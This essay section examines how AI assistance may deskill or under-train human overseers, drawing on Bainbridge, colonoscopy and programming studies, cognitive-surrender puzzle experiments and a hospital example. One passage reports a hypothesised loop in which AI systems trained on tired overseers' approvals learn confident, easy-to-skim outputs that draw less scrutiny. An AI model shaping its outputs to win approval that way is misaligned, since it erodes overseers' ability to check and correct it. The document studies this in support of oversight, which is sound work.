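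If an AI system estimates risk better than every doctor, that is a good reason to let it analyse the evidence, but not to let it set the goal or the criteria. Even if a perfect forecast puts the risk at home at 12 per cent, the man with pneumonia may still prefer to stay there.

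## Do people stay able to judge work they no longer do?

An experiment that compares people, AI systems and human-AI pairs measures how well each performs at the time. If a hospital divides its work according to the results, its doctors will stop practising some of their skills, and the same experiment might give different results a few years later.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mainly as it affects operators of industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But an operator who only watches gets out of practice. Someone who once moved a process smoothly to a new setting now overshoots, and can't tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own last adjustment. The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong,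 which requires more skill than usual.

Knowledge fades without use too. Bainbridge argues that people recall best what they use often, and that they learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also have to know the current state of the process. In manual plants, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

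Suppose the hospital's AI system handles the ordinary pneumonia cases and passes on only those it can't. A doctor who used to see 500 pneumonia patients a year now sees only the hardest 25, and she meets each of them without having followed the case earlier that evening. She no longer sees the hundreds who go home and recover, so she has less sense of how a patient who will recover looks and talks. As Bainbridge warned, automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy ones.

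The hospital may not notice a loss of skill for years, because its senior doctors learned to judge pneumonia before it had an AI system. A doctor who qualifies this year may never learn to do it alone. Bainbridge reported a similar worry about the automated plants of her day, that they were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand.

### Three reasons for missing a mistake

A doctor who approves a bad recommendation may have lost the skill to spot it, may never have had that skill, or may have the skill but not have used it. The approval looks the same in all three cases, and researchers need different experiments to tell them apart.

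| Problem | In the hospital | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill (deskilling) | A doctor who once judged pneumonia well no longer can | Test experienced people without AI before and after a period of using it, alongside similar people who never used it |
| Skill never acquired | A junior doctor has always had the estimate on her screen | Assign beginners at random to learn with or without AI, then test them all without it |
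| Effort withheld | A doctor could find the problem but doesn't look | Give people an AI system that is sometimes wrong, and see whether they catch more when they have a reason to try |

### Endoscopists on days without AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on.

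In the three months before the AI arrived, the 19 endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the AI on, the rate was 25.3 per cent, which is also below the starting rate, though that difference could be chance.

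Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, midway through the study. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from the waiting list, who may have been less likely to have adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

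Even if the AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. These endoscopists had nearly 28 years of experience on average, and three months is a short time to lose skill at finding adenomas. They also kept using the AI on other days, so they may have grown used to searching less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors become less motivated and focused when they have to decide without AI. Their study design can't distinguish that from a loss of skill.

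A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills only in the Polish study. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table gives the share of examinations in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

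| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may be temporary and disappear once people stop using AI. That would fit a lapse of attention better than a lost skill. Even a temporary effect would be a problem if a hospital's system crashed one night, because its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish endoscopists on a day without AI.

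The Norwegian result also doesn't rule out a fall almost as large as the Polish one, because a rough calculation from its confidence interval puts the experienced group's true rate afterwards between 23 and 31 per cent. The AI hadn't helped these six doctors. They may have paid little attention to it, and so had little opportunity to come to depend on it.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady and the endoscopists who were already good at it improved. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring. But endoscopists can improve a good deal in three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

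### Learning with the AI switched on

The evidence that beginners fail to acquire skills when they use AI is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign them to work with or without it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with programmers learning a library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants, mostly junior engineers, did two tasks and then took a quiz. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

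The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill people need to check code written by an AI system. The trial covered only one short session, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up within a month. It also can't show skill loss, because none of the participants knew the library at the start.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied a slightly different question, whether people understand the code they have just produced. They had 54 computing students build a variant of noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited the code directly, and the other used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines. The agent group built more accurate games but scored much lower on questions about their own code.

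All the students then added features with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, but only because they started from better code. They did worse than other students whose first version was equally good. Beginners who used the agent also handed in code as accurate as the experts' but understood less of it, so a teacher who marked only the finished game could not have told them apart.

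Other studies found no harm. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a code generator did not damage learning among 69 people aged 10 to 17. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who trained with AI later performed better than those who trained without it, but it studied only six people.

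Some of this disagreement probably arises because AI replaces practice in some cases and adds to it in others. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did worse once they no longer had it, but they chose to ask and may have differed from the rest in other ways. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to the entrants in two contests that ban AI. The qualifying rounds seem to have admitted people who used AI alongside practice and kept out those who used it instead of practicing, although both groups could produce the same work on the open practice site.

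The hospital has the same difficulty with its junior doctors. They will all make similar decisions when the AI system's estimate is on every screen, so only a test without the estimate can show who has learned to judge a patient. Researchers lack such tests at a larger scale. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning but cover few people, while records of everyday AI use cover millions but don't show what anyone learned. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

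### Cognitive surrender

To study effort, researchers need people who could find the right answer on their own and an AI system that sometimes gives the wrong one. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three such experiments using short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

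In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71 per cent when its answer was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half the puzzles and adopted four out of five of the wrong answers it gave them. They were also more confident than people without it, although about half of its answers were wrong.

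Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with using a calculator, where someone hands over one step but keeps reasoning about the problem. Cognitive surrender is an extreme form of deference, but they accept that it can be sensible when the AI system is better than the person.

The third experiment shows that participants missed some of the chatbot's mistakes because they didn't make the effort to check. Half the participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the other group. They can't have become much better at logic over seven puzzles, so many of them must have been able to reject those answers all along. But the feedback also showed them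 that the chatbot was unreliable, and the experiment can't separate the effect of learning this from the effect of the money.

Incentives and feedback raised people's accuracy but did not reduce the effect of bad advice. They raised accuracy from 42 to 64 per cent without the chatbot, and from 31 to 46 per cent when the chatbot was wrong. Wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points among people given incentives and feedback, compared with 12 among the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

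In the second experiment, a 30-second limit per puzzle cut accuracy without the chatbot from 47 to 33 per cent. Under the same limit, regular users of the chatbot scored 71 per cent when it was right and 12 per cent when it was wrong. The doctor with twenty patients waiting is in a similar position. When she has less time, a good system helps her more, but she is also less able to catch its mistakes.

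### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues combine these findings to argue that, with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseers have to follow a long, fast stream of plans and actions while doing their own work, so they take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. As the agent does more, they practise the work less and find it harder to notice when a shortcut has failed.

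Mitchell and colleagues suggest a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have, though they have not measured it. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, and a tired overseer approves whatever reads smoothly. If developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and overseers will then examine them even less.

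Their argument is convincing about how people perform while they work with an agent. It is less convincing about lasting damage, since much of the evidence they cite comes from single sessions, self-reports or fields other than AI agents, and the Norwegian endoscopists did not clearly get worse. For people who are still learning, Shen and Tamkin's trial supports their argument better.

They propose six groups of measures for developers and the organisations that use agents. The right-hand column applies them to the hospital.

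| Measure | What the hospital could do |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Ask the doctor for her own view first, or ask what evidence would change her mind |
| Decision design | Ask her only about choices that need judgment, and group related ones together |
| Monitoring of oversight | Plant known errors and see whether she catches them; check whether her reviews get shorter |
| Training and exercises | Have her judge some patients without the AI system |
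| Workload and scheduling | Enforce breaks, and rotate doctors between work with and without AI |
| Role design | Don't let anyone who gains from a quick discharge approve it |

Monitoring is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could use the data to rank doctors. Planted errors could also make doctors stop trusting the system, which is why Bainbridge advised against raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert. The hospital could lessen this problem by planting errors only in old cases and telling the doctor afterwards which errors were planted.

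### Friction or practice

Friction is any deliberate obstacle that makes people think before they accept an answer. In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose, but do not test, having AI agents argue against each other in front of the user, who then has to settle the dispute. The logic-puzzle experiment gives friction some indirect support, since people used AI more when asking cost them less. But having physicians commit to an answer first did not help in the heart-sound experiment, and an obstacle can become routine. Bainbridge observes that operators who have to keep a log so that they pay attention can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

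Friction takes time, too. If answering one probing question takes the doctor two minutes, answering one for each of twenty patients takes 40 of her 80 minutes. People may also avoid software that slows them down. In a study by Balepur and colleagues, students preferred the agent because it was quick and easy, even though they reported understanding less.

The larger limitation is that friction can only bring out a skill that someone already has. A junior doctor who never learned what a deteriorating patient looks like won't learn it by being asked whether she is sure. She needs practice, which Tomašev and colleagues would provide by leaving people some tasks that an AI system could do. Bainbridge had suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator if managers dismissed the idea.

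Practice on real patients can do harm. In the example used for the formal models, the doctor gets 8 per cent of ordinary cases wrong and the AI system gets 5 per cent wrong. If the hospital gives her 100 of every 1,000 such patients, at 24 minutes each, it should expect three more wrong decisions and will use 40 hours of her time. Those 100 patients bear the added risk for the benefit of patients who come in when the system fails. The hospital can reduce the harm by having the system check her decisions afterwards, which would also give her the feedback that Bainbridge considers essential.

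Doctors could practise on old cases without putting anyone at risk, and the hospital already knows how those cases turned out. But a file contains only what somebody wrote down, so practising on files can't teach a doctor to ask who is at home with the patient. She would be training mainly on the part of the job that the AI system does best. Bainbridge saw a similar limit in simulators, which can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, and recommended using them to teach general strategies.

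Neither Tomašev and colleagues nor Mitchell and colleagues tested how much practice is enough. Hospitals will also be tempted to cut practice when it matters most. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely need to step in. In Gan and Gan's model, by contrast, an organisation with a very good automated checker pays for no routine practice.

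### Moving up to other skills

Some people expect users to adapt. Users learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, and they may learn the same about agents, giving up some old skills for more valuable ones. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people evaluate what a search engine returns but must authorise what an agent does, and that agents are changing too fast for anyone to adapt. This speed is a reason for caution now, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt later.

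Programmers seem to be acquiring new skills. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that fluency with AI tools was a separate skill, which seniority did not reliably predict. Some developers understood code they hadn't written because they had made the AI follow a form they knew. This worked only when the AI had followed that form, so someone still had to check whether it had.

Developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported having less control over the design of their software when they used AI, and losing track more often of what their code was supposed to do. If AI were moving them up to higher-level work, we would expect them to report more control over design. But they also reported finding and fixing bugs, and solving hard problems on their own, about as often as they did without AI. The survey recorded developers' impressions of their own work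 and did not test their ability.

Losing a skill does no harm if the remaining job doesn't depend on it. An engineer who has forgotten long division can still see that a bridge shouldn't weigh four grams. The doctor can probably forget how to measure a shadow on an X-ray, as long as she can tell when the measurement doesn't fit the patient. But higher-level judgment may depend on the lower-level skill. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who knew more about programming understood their code better even when the agent had written it.

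### When the best division undoes itself

In the simplest formal model, the doctor took the patients who live alone and the AI system took all the others. For each patient living alone, the expected loss was 10 units with the doctor and 20 with the system. This division was the best one as long as the doctor's error rate stayed at 8 per cent.

Without the ordinary cases, she slowly gets worse. Once her error rate passes 18 per cent, her cost exceeds the AI system's, and the same formula assigns the patients who live alone to the system as well. Their chance of a wrong decision is now 20 per cent instead of 8, although the hospital followed the best rule at every step. No study has measured a decline that large, but the hospital's calculation would also miss a smaller one unless the hospital kept measuring her error rate and included the value of practice.

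Loss of skill is a problem for all five models to some degree. An executor leaves the planning to the doctor, so she mainly risks losing the ability to carry out the steps. An autonomous agent takes over both planning and execution, so she risks losing both skills. A level of automation that suits a doctor who trained without AI may be too high for her successor, and a joint cognitive system may perform well for years while the person in it becomes unable to work alone. Skill loss is most damaging to shared cognition under human control, because that model relies on the doctor's final judgment in every disagreement.

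Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, or authority exceed ability, can therefore be broken without anyone changing the doctor's duties. She signs the same discharges under the same rules but can no longer judge them. The hospital can find this out only by testing her without the AI system and comparing the result with one from before the system arrived. Budzyń and colleagues could detect a fall in performance in Poland because the centres had three months of records from before they introduced AI.
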